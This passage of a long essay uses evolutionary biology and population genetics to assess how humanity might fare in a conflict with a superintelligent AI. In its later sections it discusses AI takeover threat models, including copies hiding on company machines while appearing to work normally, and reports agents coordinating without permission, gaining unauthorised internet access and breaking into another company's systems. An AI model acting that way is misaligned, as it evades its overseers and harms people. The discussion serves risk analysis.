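Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, worked out what each kind of speed contributes when one population's gain is the other's loss. Their model is a simple game. Each host plays A or B, each parasite plays C or D, and the payoffs are as follows:

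| | Parasite plays C | Parasite plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Host plays A | Host 1, parasite 0 | Host 0, parasite 1 |
| Host plays B | Host 0, parasite 1 | Host 1, parasite 0 |

If all hosts play A and all parasites play C, the hosts are ahead. A mutant parasite that plays D does better than the others, and its descendants take over. The hosts are then behind until a mutant host that plays B spreads, which makes C the better move for parasites again.

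At each step of the model, one individual reproduces and one individual in the same population dies, so each population's size stays constant. An individual's chance of reproducing is proportional to 1 + wπ, where π is its average payoff and w is the strength of selection. A population with shorter generations gets more of the steps. Offspring usually inherit their parent's move but occasionally mutate to the other one.

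Veller and colleagues took two identical populations of 50 and handicapped one of them in one way. They made its generations ten times longer, its mutation rate ten times lower or selection on it ten times weaker, or they gave it 25 members and the other side 250. In every case, the handicapped side was behind more often than ahead after 50,000 generations. After only 50 generations, weak selection and small numbers mattered most. Long generations mattered a little, and a low mutation rate made no visible difference, because the outcome still depended mainly on which variants each side had at the start. A conflict that ended quickly would depend more on the defences people already had than on how fast they could produce new ones.

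The long-run result has an exact form when mutations are rare and the two populations are equal in size and under equally strong selection. Let r be the rate at which new mutations arise in population 1 divided by the rate in population 2. Breeding twice as fast raises r exactly as much as mutating twice as often. Let γ = (1 + w)^(N−1), where N is the size of each population. This is how many times likelier a useful mutation is to take over a population than a harmful one. It follows from the formula that Veller and colleagues derive that population 1 is ahead for this share of the time:

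(1 + γr) / ((1 + γ)(1 + r))

If mutations arise equally fast on both sides (r = 1), each side leads half the time. With 50 individuals on each side and w at 0.05, γ is about 11. A side whose mutations arise ten times as fast then leads 84 per cent of the time, and a side a thousand times as fast leads 92 per cent of the time. In very large populations, γ is also very large, and these figures rise to 91 and 99.9 per cent. The slower side still leads occasionally, because its opponent also has to wait for the right mutation.

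The model supports the common claim that faster evolution helps when one side's gain is the other's loss, whether the speed comes from a large population, a high mutation rate, short generations or strong selection. (In some mutually beneficial relationships, the slower partner gains the larger share, which biologists call the Red King effect.) A population can also make up for a disadvantage in one of these factors with an advantage in another. Veller and colleagues note that bacteria evolving against viruses often have much higher mutation rates than bacteria that face no viruses.

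However, the populations in the model cannot shrink, so a side that led for only one day in a thousand would still survive. In a war with a superintelligence, humanity could be destroyed during the other 999 days.

### Life and dinner

In 1979 the zoologists Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, explained why selection is often stronger on one side than on the other. In their example from Aesop, a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox with a mutation that slows it down can lose many chases and still raise cubs, but a rabbit that loses one dies. Dawkins and Krebs therefore argued that mutations that make an animal lose races can survive longer among foxes than among rabbits. They called this the life-dinner principle. It also holds in the model of Veller and colleagues, where the side with more at stake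 does better.

In disease, the principle tends to favour the parasite. According to the website Frozen Evolution, a defeated host generally loses only part of its ability to reproduce, while a defeated parasite may leave no descendants. In gonorrhoea, for example, a bacterium that cannot withstand the antibiotic dies, but a patient who catches a resistant strain usually lives.

Brockhurst and colleagues think selection is about equally strong on both sides in most host-parasite pairs, and that an imbalance is more typical of predators and prey. The balance depends largely on how harmful the parasite is. Anther smuts, for instance, are fungi that stop the wildflower *Silene* from reproducing. According to *Local adaptation of both plant and pathogen* (VanWallendael, Wijewardana and colleagues, 2025), the resulting selection for resistance can be so strong that the fungus ends up poorly adapted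 to the plants around it.

Their own experiment concerned a milder parasite. They planted hundreds of genetic types of switchgrass, a North American prairie grass, in ten gardens from South Dakota to Texas and measured how badly a leaf rust infected each one. The northern rust had adapted to northern switchgrass and the southern rust to southern switchgrass. The grass had also adapted, but mainly to its local environment, and northern types survive freezing winters better. The team suggests that both species can be well adapted at once when a parasite matters less to its host than other dangers do. The rust, however, must infect the grass to survive.

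In *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, McLean, Herberstein and Kokko describe the life-dinner principle and the rare-enemy principle as pulling in opposite directions. Under the rare-enemy principle, defences have drawbacks, so if an enemy seldom attacks, individuals without a defence may do better on average than those with one, even if an attack would be fatal.

In an open conflict with a superintelligence that merely wanted land or energy people were using, humanity would be running for its life and the AI for its dinner. The life-dinner principle would seem to favour humanity, but only if some people survived, because selection acts through survivors. Foxes made rabbits faster by catching some and missing others. An attack that killed everyone would exert no selection, because no variant would do better than any other. In the Price equation, the average number of copies,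 w̄, would be zero, and the equation would be undefined because it divides by w̄.

A population can evolve resistance to an attack and still lose almost all its members. Suppose one rabbit in a hundred resists a new disease, and each outbreak kills 10 per cent of the resistant rabbits and 90 per cent of the others. After three outbreaks, 88 per cent of the surviving rabbits are resistant. But if the rabbits have no time to breed between outbreaks, fewer than one in a hundred of the original population is still alive.

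The life-dinner principle is about selection, which makes a lineage of rabbits faster whether or not any rabbit is frightened. People who fear for their lives also try harder, and this might help them within a single generation, but that is a separate effect.

The principle may favour AI before any open conflict begins. If runaway AI programs lived by stealing computing time, purges would strongly select for programs that hide. Like the fox or the switchgrass, the victims would lose little, only some money, and so would have limited reason to improve their defences. The rare-enemy principle makes this worse, because nobody has yet had to survive an attack by a superintelligence, and defences against such an attack would compete for money with defences against everyday threats.

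### Who leads in nature

Biologists often judge which side is ahead by testing for local adaptation. They might collect parasites and hosts from two lakes and expose hosts from each lake to parasites from both. If the parasites infect hosts from their own lake more easily than hosts from the other lake, they have probably evolved to exploit the local hosts. If they infect local hosts less easily, those hosts have probably evolved to resist them.

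Parasites lead more often than hosts in such tests, but far from always. *A synthesis of experimental work on parasite local adaptation* (Greischar and Koskella, 2007) pooled 54 studies of 57 host-parasite systems. Theory had predicted that parasites would adapt better to local hosts if they migrated more, reproduced more often or did more harm. The results supported the prediction about migration, since studies of parasites that migrated more than their hosts found local adaptation significantly more often than studies of parasites that migrated relatively little.

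Hoeksema and Forde reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. According to *When do species adapt to each other?*, a summary from NESCent, the American research centre where Hoeksema worked, they compared 29 host-parasite interactions, including worms in snails, bacteria on plants and ticks on birds. In the studies that tested every combination of hosts and parasites, parasites showed significant local adaptation only if their genes moved between populations more than their hosts' genes did. This relationship disappeared when they included studies with less complete designs, according to the abstract in NESCent's *Jason Hoeksema's new paper* (2008).

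Hoeksema and Forde (2007), in *The role of biology and biologists*, reported that the relative generation times of host and parasite did not explain significant variation in how well parasites infected local hosts. Some mathematical models give the same result. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that the side with shorter generations wins. The study covered only twenty-nine interactions, and it measured how well parasites were adapted to their local hosts, which is only one way of being ahead. A parasite that infected hosts everywhere equally well would have a clear lead but show no local adaptation.

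Migration helps parasites adapt to local hosts, even though the migrants evolved elsewhere, because a parasite population often lacks the genetic variants it needs and migrants supply them. Hosts can benefit in the same way. Penczykowski and colleagues cite pipefish, whose genes move between populations more than those of their bacterial parasites, and which show signs of adaptation to the local bacteria.

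In a conflict between people and AI, the borrowed code that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about would correspond to migrants. Countries that share defences could benefit in the same way if the information reaches them in time.

### Bacteria and viruses in the laboratory

Field studies cannot easily separate the effect of migration from other differences between species, but laboratory studies can. Morgan, Brockhurst and colleagues (2007), in *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites*, used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus, whose arms race escalates at first and later cycles. Both can reproduce in about 40 minutes, so neither had much advantage in generation time. The host bacteria still tend to stay ahead, probably because they have more variants for selection to act on. Their populations are 100 to 1,000 times larger than the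 virus's, and their genome is more than 100 times as long.

The team let 18 populations of bacteria and virus evolve together for twelve days, then split each population into six tubes, one for each of six levels of migration. They put the tubes at each level into groups of three. Every 48 hours, they mixed between 0 and 50 per cent of the liquid from the three tubes in each group, depending on the migration level, and shared it out among them again, so that bacteria and viruses migrated together. After twelve rounds, they tested the bacteria against viruses from their own tubes and from the other migration levels.

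Migration helped the virus more than the bacteria, although both migrated equally. Any migration made bacteria less resistant to the viruses in their own tubes, and the amount made no difference. Across all the treatments, the viruses' ability to infect bacteria rose with migration and levelled off at a migration rate of about 1 per cent. The bacteria's resistance also peaked at that rate but declined at higher ones.

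Morgan and colleagues suggest that heavy migration let the most successful strain of bacteria spread to every tube and displace slower-growing strains that could resist a wider range of viruses. That resistance might have been useful later, but natural selection could not preserve it for future use when it gave no advantage yet. People could deliberately keep an expensive defence that they did not yet need, though they often fail to.

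The experiment also shows that a host can adapt faster than its parasite. The bacteria led because they were more numerous and varied, and the virus narrowed the gap when variants came in from elsewhere. A lead that depends on having more variants can therefore shrink when the other side gets them from another source.

### Worms that died out

In *Running with the Red Queen: Host-Parasite Coevolution Selects for Biparental Sex*, Morran and colleagues (2011) exposed populations of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm, to *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill the worms and wipe out whole populations. The worm can either fertilise its own eggs or mate with a male (outcrossing). Outcrossing produces new combinations of the parents' genes, while self-fertilisation leaves a family of worms nearly genetically uniform.

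Some worm populations could reproduce either by self-fertilisation or by outcrossing (mating with other worms). When the bacteria evolved along with these worms, outcrossing became more common. When the bacteria could not evolve, outcrossing rose at first but then fell back to about 20 per cent, the same as in worms never exposed to the bacteria, according to *the red queen sex and nematode worms* on the blog A Schooner of Science. Bacteria that did not change favoured new combinations of genes only until the worms had adapted to them.

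The team also tested worms that could only fertilise themselves and worms that always mated. When the bacteria coevolved with them, the self-fertilising worms died out within about 20 generations, while the mating worms survived. According to the review *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, bacteria that coevolved with worms became significantly better at infecting them than bacteria that faced worms which did not evolve.

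The bacterial parasite can divide many times in the life of one worm. The outcrossing worms still survived because outcrossing kept producing new combinations of genes. The self-fertilising worms faced the same parasite but could not evolve fast enough.

Later experiments limit how far this generalises. Parrish, Penley and Morran (2016), in *The Integral Role of Genetic Variation in the Evolution of Outcrossing*, found that the same parasite made outcrossing more common in genetically varied populations, but not in inbred ones. Mixing genes helps little if the parents are almost identical. In *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, by Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013), outcrossing males became rarer when the worms coevolved with a different bacterium, because it harmed males more. The parasite also has to be harmful enough to maintain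 outcrossing, as the title of Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, indicates.

People also mix their genes in every generation, but this would help little against a superintelligence that could change its weapons within days. The worms are more useful as evidence that a host can survive a fixed enemy but die out once that enemy starts to adapt. Forecasts based on humanity's record against fixed dangers, such as earthquakes or ice ages, therefore may not hold for an enemy that adapts.

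### What counts as winning

In an escalating race, each side can improve greatly without gaining anything on the other, as sticklebacks and their tapeworms show. The fish and this tapeworm have similar generation times. Kalbe, Eizaguirre and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocal cross infection of sticklebacks with the diphyllobothriidean cestode Schistocephalus solidus*, bred 1,200 sticklebacks from two places, a Norwegian lake where the tapeworm is common and a German lagoon where it is much rarer. They gave most of the fish a single tapeworm larva from one place or the other and dissected them 84 days later. The figures below give the average weight of the worm as a percentage of the weight of fish and worm together:

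| | Norwegian tapeworm | German tapeworm |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian stickleback | 17.3 | 6.9 |
| German stickleback | 24.8 | 17.6 |

Norwegian worms grew larger than German worms in fish from either country, and Norwegian fish kept worms from either country smaller than German fish did. Both the Norwegian worms and the Norwegian fish seem to have gone further in the arms race. But the two fish populations did about equally well against their local worms, so comparing only local pairs would not reveal the difference.

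For the same reason, biologists who want to detect an arms race test hosts against parasites from the past. In *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, Koskella and Parr (2015) collected and froze leaves from eight trees in an Oxfordshire park each month from June to September. They tested 768 samples of September bacteria against viruses from all four months. The bacteria resisted viruses from earlier months better than those from September, however old the earlier viruses were and whichever tree they came from. We would expect this pattern from escalation, in which a new defence works against all earlier attacks.

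In a cycle, by contrast, parasites keep adapting to whichever host type is common at the time, so defences that worked against last month's parasites may fail against older ones. The viruses followed this pattern in earlier tests on the same horse chestnut trees. They were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months before. One side may therefore appear to escalate while the other appears to cycle.

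In an escalating race, one side can build a lasting lead and may drive the other to extinction. In a cyclical race, no type stays ahead for long, because success makes it common and therefore a better target. The best a host population can do in a cyclical race is keep enough rare types in reserve.

The kind of race also depends on the environment. Brockhurst and colleagues report that *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and its virus escalate in a nutrient-rich liquid but cycle in soil, where food is scarce and resistance reduces the bacteria's fitness more. They also expect rapid, one-directional change at first when a parasite moves to a new host, because neither side has adapted to the other. A conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would be new in this sense, so escalation is probably the better model for its early stages.

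Dawkins and Krebs list several possible outcomes of an arms race besides extinction. One side may reach its best possible state and keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle into an arrangement that neither can easily improve on, as flowers and bees have done. Or the race may cycle endlessly. They also raise the possibility that the race itself could hasten a lineage's extinction, in a passage from their conclusion quoted in Evilutionary Biologist's *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008). If so, a side could keep improving its weapons and still be worse off for having entered the race.

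Cycles carry some risk too. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* (Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen, 2020) compares several models in which two types of host and two types of parasite take turns being common. Eventually one type disappears by chance, and the cycle stops unless mutation or migration brings that type back. Types disappear sooner when population sizes can change than when they are fixed, as in the model of Veller and colleagues. A host population that shrinks after each defeat may therefore lose the rare types it needs to recover from the next one.

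## Human numbers and human generations

Eight billion people can produce a great many mutations, but a human generation takes about 28 years, so even a beneficial mutation spreads slowly.

### One mutation in bacteria and in people

In a bacterium such as *E. coli*, a mutation that changes one particular letter of DNA into another particular letter occurs about once in 15 billion divisions. A billion bacteria that divide every half-hour would therefore produce it about once in 15 generations, or every seven or eight hours.

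People make more DNA copying errors per generation than bacteria do, because many cell divisions separate a parent's conception from a child's. A given mutation arises in roughly one in 250 million of the sets of DNA that parents pass on. Parents have about 130 million babies a year, and each baby receives two sets, so the mutation arises about once a year somewhere in the world, or nearly 30 times per human generation. Humanity therefore has a much better supply of mutations per generation than the billion bacteria.

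Most new mutations disappear by chance even when they are useful, because the first carriers may happen to leave no offspring. A new mutation with advantage s escapes this early loss with a probability of about 2s. If carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than others (s = 0.1), about one in five such mutations takes hold. The bacteria would then wait a day and a half for a mutation that lasted, and people would wait about five years.

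The mutation then has to spread. In a stable population of N people, who each carry two copies of a gene, a successful mutation reaches nearly everyone after roughly this many generations:

(2/s) ln(2N)

While the mutation is rare it multiplies at a steady rate, which is why the formula contains a logarithm. It takes (1/s) ln(2N) generations to go from a single copy to half of all copies, and the old variant takes about as long again to dwindle to its last copy. With s = 0.1 and eight billion people, the total is about 470 generations. For people that is some 13,000 years, longer than anyone has farmed. An equally large population of bacteria would need ten days. (Bacteria carry one copy of each gene, so N should replace 2N, but this saves them only a few hours.)

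Waiting for the mutation accounts for about five of those 13,000 years, so a mutation rate a thousand times higher would shorten the total by only about five years. If people had a new generation every year, the mutation would spread in under five centuries. Doubling the population would make the mutation appear sooner but would add 14 generations, or nearly 400 years, to the time it takes to reach everyone.

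Even a genetic variant that doubled the number of its carriers' offspring would take about 70 generations, or 1,900 years, to spread through the population. Humanity therefore cannot adapt quickly through genetic change, however many people there are. It can adapt quickly only by learning, which can spread a new defence in weeks.

### Evolutionary rescue

The calculation assumes a constant population size, but a population under deadly attack shrinks and has to adapt before it dies out. Biologists call adaptation that prevents extinction evolutionary rescue.

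Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, model a population whose environment suddenly becomes so harsh that ordinary individuals can no longer replace themselves. Their numbers shrink by a fixed proportion each generation. Carriers of a rare variant increase, but at first they are too few to affect the total. If the carriers survive, the total population follows a U-shaped curve, falling as the ordinary individuals disappear and rising once the carriers outnumber them.

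Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, set out the standard formula for the probability of rescue. When the variant is rare and its advantage modest, it comes to approximately

P = 1 − e^(−2N(s − δ)(p + μ/δ))

Here N is the population size when the change comes, δ is the proportion by which ordinary individuals decline each generation, and s is the variant's advantage, which must exceed δ. p is the share of individuals who already carry the variant, and μ is the rate at which mutation produces it. There are Np carriers at the start, and about Nμ/δ more arise while the population declines. Each has a chance of about 2(s − δ) of founding a line that lasts. Multiplying the total number of carriers by this chance gives the expected number of lasting lines, and the population dies out only if there are none.

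Suppose an attack halved the number of people in each generation, one person in a million had a protective variant, and the number of carriers grew by 10 per cent a generation. Among eight billion people there would be 8,000 carriers, each with a nearly one-in-five chance of founding a lasting line. In this model, a population that large makes rescue almost certain. New mutations would add only about 60 carriers if a single-letter change in DNA gave protection.

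They do much less for its members. In the same example, the population would shrink for about 20 generations, to a low of about 60,000 people, or one for every 130,000 alive at the start. It would take about 4,000 years to return to eight billion. Nearly every family alive when the attack began would have died out.

A faster attack would leave less time for new mutations, so survival would depend more on variants that people already carried. Orr and Unckless also show that populations that recover from a rapid decline take longer to do so, because even the carriers increase more slowly.

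The model assumes that the environment changes only once. If a superintelligence struck again with a different weapon when the population was at its lowest, N in the formula would be 60,000 instead of eight billion, and the variant that had saved the survivors might be useless.

### Slow breeders in humanity's own record

People have already been the more intelligent side in a long conflict with other animals, although they mostly wanted food or land, not the animals' extinction. According to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* (2020), at least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500. The largest species fared worst. Of 57 plant-eating mammal species averaging a tonne or more, 11 survived to the year 1000. Few small species disappeared in the same period, and rats, insects and microbes are still plentiful.

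Humans' greater intelligence was enough to wipe out mammoths and ground sloths, often without any plan to do so, but it failed against enemies that breed quickly. Pessimists can infer that humans, who also breed slowly, would be in the mammoths' position against a superintelligent AI.

Large animals also tend to breed slowly, so the extinction record alone does not show whether size or slow breeding made them vulnerable. Johnson (2002), in *Determinants of loss of mammal species during the Late Quaternary ‘megafauna’ extinctions*, separated the two by comparing nine groups of mammals in which some species had died out and others had survived. The body weight above which extinction became more likely than survival varied widely, from under 10 kilograms in lemurs to more than 350 in deer and in cattle and their relatives. The breeding rate at that threshold was nearly the same in every group,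 at about one offspring per female per year (mean 0.98, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.16). Once Johnson accounted for breeding rate, size did not help explain which species died out. Johnson estimated the rates for extinct species from the relation between size and breeding in their living relatives.

People fall well below that line. Even without contraception, a woman who breastfeeds her children typically has one every two to four years.

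Johnson argues that slow-breeding species cannot replace even modest losses. If a female raised a single calf every few years, hunters who occasionally killed a young animal could keep deaths above births until the species was gone, perhaps over a very long time. This would also explain why archaeologists have found little evidence of mass killing. By the same reasoning, a hostile AI would not need one devastating weapon to wipe out humanity if it could keep human deaths slightly above births for long enough.

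Two further results weaken the hope that humanity could fight off a superintelligent AI. Large cats died out in much the same pattern as their prey, so teeth and claws do not seem to have helped. Long experience of a cleverer enemy did not save slow-breeding mammals in northern Eurasia either. They had lived alongside earlier human hunters for a very long time, but did at least as badly as slow breeders in Australia and the Americas, where mammals had no such experience.

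### The dispute over climate

The climate also changed during these extinctions, and researchers still disagree about how much it contributed to them. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (2014) covers 177 species of large mammal that disappeared from the world or from a whole continent, and links their loss to humans rather than climate change. Losses differed greatly by region. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* describes them as moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and tropical Asia, more severe in the Americas and nearly total among the large animals of Australasia.

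*Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* (2021) examines the loss of large animals from Sahul, the continent that Australia and New Guinea formed when the sea was lower. It found that species did not die out in order of how vulnerable their populations were. It also reports growing agreement that changes in climate and new pressure from people acted together.

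This weakens a simple account in which hunters eliminated species one after another, starting with the slowest breeders. It weakens Johnson's result less, because that result is about which species died out, not when. A vulnerable species could have lasted a long time if people were slow to reach its habitat.

Johnson argued against the environmental explanation that burning by people and a drying climate together caused the extinctions in Australia. Fire should have harmed animals that lived in trees and thick vegetation and helped those in open country, but the open-country animals died out more often. Climate and hunting could still have combined in other ways. For example, a worsening climate might have broken up a species' range, and hunters might then have killed off the separated populations.

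If climate was a major cause of the extinctions, they are weaker evidence of what a more intelligent opponent can do. They would still be evidence that slow breeders are vulnerable, because such species recover slowly from losses of any kind. Nor is it reassuring if climate and an intelligent opponent caused the extinctions together, since a superintelligence might also be able to make people's surroundings worse while attacking them.

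### Why people might outlast the mammoths

Humans far outnumber any large wild mammal and live on every continent. Their food comes from millions of farms, and small groups live on remote islands, in polar stations and aboard submarines. To wipe out humanity, an enemy would have to reach nearly everyone, while the hunters who killed off the mammoths faced a much smaller population.

Johnson's survivors offer some support for this, suggesting that slow breeders could survive if people seldom met them. Johnson found 29 living species that breed so slowly that they were unlikely to survive. Three-quarters of them live in forest or other habitats where it is hard to see far, compared with about 42 per cent of the extinct species. Among animals under 100 kilograms, 68 per cent of the slow-breeding survivors live in trees, compared with 23 per cent of the extinct species. Only three of the 29 had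 no such protection from people: the short-beaked echidna and the two species of bison. Hunters have nearly exterminated both bison species in recent times.

But those animals were hard to find for hunters who walked on the ground and relied on daylight. An AI with satellites and heat-sensing drones would not have these limits. Prehistoric hunters also weren't trying to find every last monkey, as an enemy bent on extermination would. Wide dispersal doesn't guarantee survival either, since mammoths once ranged from western Europe to North America and still went extinct.

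A better reply is that the number of people may matter less than the number of independent groups that respond in different ways. Suppose each of n groups has a probability q of surviving an attack, and one group's fate does not affect another's. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is only 1 per cent, a single group has a 1 per cent chance of surviving, whatever its size. With 300 independent groups, the chance that at least one survives is 95 per cent. A few hundred isolated, self-sustaining communities could therefore give the species a better chance of survival than several billion people who depend on the same power grids and follow the same instructions. A community's responses, unlike its genes, could also change within one generation.

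Tanaka and Wahl found an unexpected advantage of small populations. They considered a variant that is normally slightly harmful but becomes essential after the environment changes. Selection keeps such a variant rare in a large population, but in a small one chance can outweigh selection, so that after many generations either everyone carries the variant or nobody does. Very small populations may therefore survive because all their members already carry it, and very large ones because they contain many carriers. The risk of extinction can be highest at some size in between.

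Human habits could work in a similar way. A community that grows its own food and stays off the internet accepts a daily inconvenience that most people would not. If an attack came through computer networks or food supplies, that community might already have the defence that everyone else lacked. Most small communities would not have the right habit, though, and would have few members left to develop it.

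Real groups are also less independent than the formula requires. They trade, share technology and depend on some of the same medicines. A superintelligence could find out what had protected one group and use a different method against it. The optimist's argument is strongest for an attack that happens once, or for an AI that does not care whether a few remote communities remain.

### How many copies of an AI could run

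The human population is large compared with that of mammoths, but it may not be large compared with the possible number of AI systems. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on the blog Cold Takes, to show that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people.

Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just trained the first AI with human-level abilities already has the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that the training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. On these figures, the computing used in training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for a year, which is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. These copies could then earn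 money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on it.

More recent estimates start from the chips and models that companies actually have. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, needed many more tokens than that to do a day's worth of software work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. A third method, which compares OpenAI's computing power with a rough estimate of the brain's, gives only about 100,000.

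Other forecasts consider AI that is more capable than GPT-5. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated what a leading company could run by the end of 2027 with 6 per cent of its computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, asked how many expert researchers' work a single developer's present hardware could do, once AI reached that level at today's running costs. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counted AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality, and thinks that demand for them will limit their number more than computing power will. The estimates measure different things:

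| Source | What the estimate counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Copies that one developer could run for a year after training the first human-level AI | 300 million |
| Denain and colleagues | Human workers whose output OpenAI could match in 2025, on tasks that AI can do | 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
| Dean | Superintelligent copies at the leading company by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person | 1 million |
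| Chan and colleagues | Top researchers whose work one developer could match, given expert-level AI | At least millions |
| Shiller | AI systems with mind-like traits worldwide by the early 2030s | Possibly hundreds of millions |

None of these figures approaches the human population of eight billion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, a standard chip for AI work. Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s to run its models. If all the world's AI chips had been used only to run models, and as efficiently as OpenAI's were, the total would have been about 230 million workers, or 3 per cent of humanity.

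The AI population can grow much faster than the human one, which increases by about 1 per cent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that developers could run 25 times as many copies after one year if they kept the models' abilities the same, because models become about 10 times as efficient and the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* later reported that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, which suggests that the efficiency estimate was not too high.

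If their number grew 25-fold each year, OpenAI's seven million AI workers of October 2025 would outnumber humanity by about the end of 2027. If it only tripled each year, as the world's stock of AI computing power did in 2025, they would do so in early 2032. Developers usually prefer a better model to more copies of an old one, so they will probably not use their gains to run that many copies. Humanity would then face fewer but more capable opponents, which is not reassuring.

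Differences in speed make headcounts even less meaningful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, although slow machinery and experiments might hold them back. At 50 times human speed, Dean's million copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people and could finish a year's planning in about a week.

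AI could therefore outnumber humans within a few years, at least when measured by the amount of work it could do. But a million copies of one model may amount to a single variant, so AI might not gain the variety that large populations usually have. Its protection from accidental extinction would also depend on how many places the copies ran in, not only on how many copies there were.

For now, the difference between human and AI populations favours people, because nobody can switch off a human population. An AI population can multiply a thousandfold in a few years, far faster than a human one, but it can also vanish when a data centre loses power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud companies, which could also shut the AI population down.

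Karnofsky expects that a large population of AI systems would find a way round this. They could persuade or pay people to rent servers for them, or keep running on a company's own machines while appearing to do their normal work. A modest number of secure sites might house enough copies to develop weapons and recruit more helpers. His argument depends on the copies working together against people, and there is now some evidence that AI systems can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work separately on tests of their hacking ability. The agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. There were far fewer of them than the millions in Karnofsky's argument, and nothing in the account suggests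 that they wanted to harm humanity.

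## Adaptation without genetic change: immune systems, culture and machine learning

A useful mutation would take thousands of years to spread through humanity, while influenza viruses multiply in hours. Most people who catch influenza still recover within two weeks, without any change in their inherited genes, because their bodies contain populations of immune cells that mutate, compete and multiply far faster than people do. People can also adapt by learning from one another, and so can AI systems.

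### Evolution inside one body

Antibodies are proteins that stick to germs and disable them or mark them for destruction. White blood cells called B cells make them, and each B cell makes only one kind. Humans have about 20,000 genes, far too few to have a separate one for every germ. Each young B cell assembles its own antibody genes at random from a stock of short DNA segments. For the larger part of the antibody, the heavy chain, it joins one of about 40 V segments to one of 23 D segments and one of six J segments, which allows some 5,500 combinations. The light chain uses only V and J segments and allows about 320. Pairing the two chains allows nearly 1.8 million combinations, and random additions and deletions where the segments join raise the total to many billions.

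B cells do all this before they meet a germ, so most of their antibodies never prove useful. But when a new virus arrives, a few of the body's billions of B cells happen to bind it, and those cells multiply. Some release antibodies within days. Others move into germinal centres, small clusters of cells in the lymph nodes and spleen, where their antibodies improve.

B cells divide and mutate their antibody genes in one zone of a germinal centre. In another zone, they compete to capture pieces of the virus and show them to helper T cells, a different kind of white blood cell. The B cells that bind best receive the strongest signals to multiply, then return to the first zone to divide and mutate again. Many of the others die. After several rounds, the surviving cells usually bind the virus much more tightly than their ancestors did.

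Antibody genes in these cells mutate about once per 1,000 DNA letters, roughly a million times the normal rate, according to the review *Immunoglobulins or Antibodies*. The B cell's other genes do not mutate this way. The relevant stretch is about 700 letters long, so a new cell acquires 0.7 mutations on average. *Optimality of Mutation and Selection in Germinal Centers* estimates that half of these mutations have no effect, 30 per cent are lethal and 20 per cent change how strongly the antibody binds. If each cell in a germinal centre of 2,000 divided once a day, they would produce 4,000 new cells a day, carrying about 560 mutations that affected binding. Most of those mutations would weaken it, and the cells with them would tend to lose the next competition.

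Estimates of how fast B cells divide vary. *Optimality of Mutation and Selection* assumes three to four divisions a day, whereas *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* (Pae, Schwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured average of 3.9 divisions in three days in mice. Even at one division a day, B cells would go through about 10,000 generations in one human generation of 28 years.

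Such a high mutation rate could also ruin a good antibody, but B cells mutate between tests and copy a successful gene almost unchanged while they multiply. A very successful B cell can multiply so quickly that its descendants take over a germinal centre within days. Ten rounds of division would produce 1,024 cells, and at the usual mutation rate only about 18 would still have the original heavy-chain gene. In 12 such bursts, Pae and colleagues found the original gene in about a third of the cells on average. When they stimulated B cells to multiply rapidly, mutation stopped for the first two days and then resumed.

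This is natural selection among the cells inside one person, who can lose huge numbers of B cells without noticing. The host can therefore adapt quickly even though it breeds slowly, without waiting for people with poor defences to die. Some of the successful cells also survive for years and respond faster if the same germ returns.

The immune system has limits that matter for the comparison with AI. A good antibody response to a new germ takes a week or two, which is too slow against a disease that kills sooner. The gonococcus changes its surface proteins so often that people who have recovered can catch it again. Antibodies also don't protect against harms such as gunshots or starvation. One adult's immune system cannot pass what it has acquired to another's, and a baby keeps its mother's antibodies only for months. Vaccination overcomes this last limit, because doctors who knew how to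 protect people against smallpox could teach the method to other doctors anywhere.

### How fast culture changes

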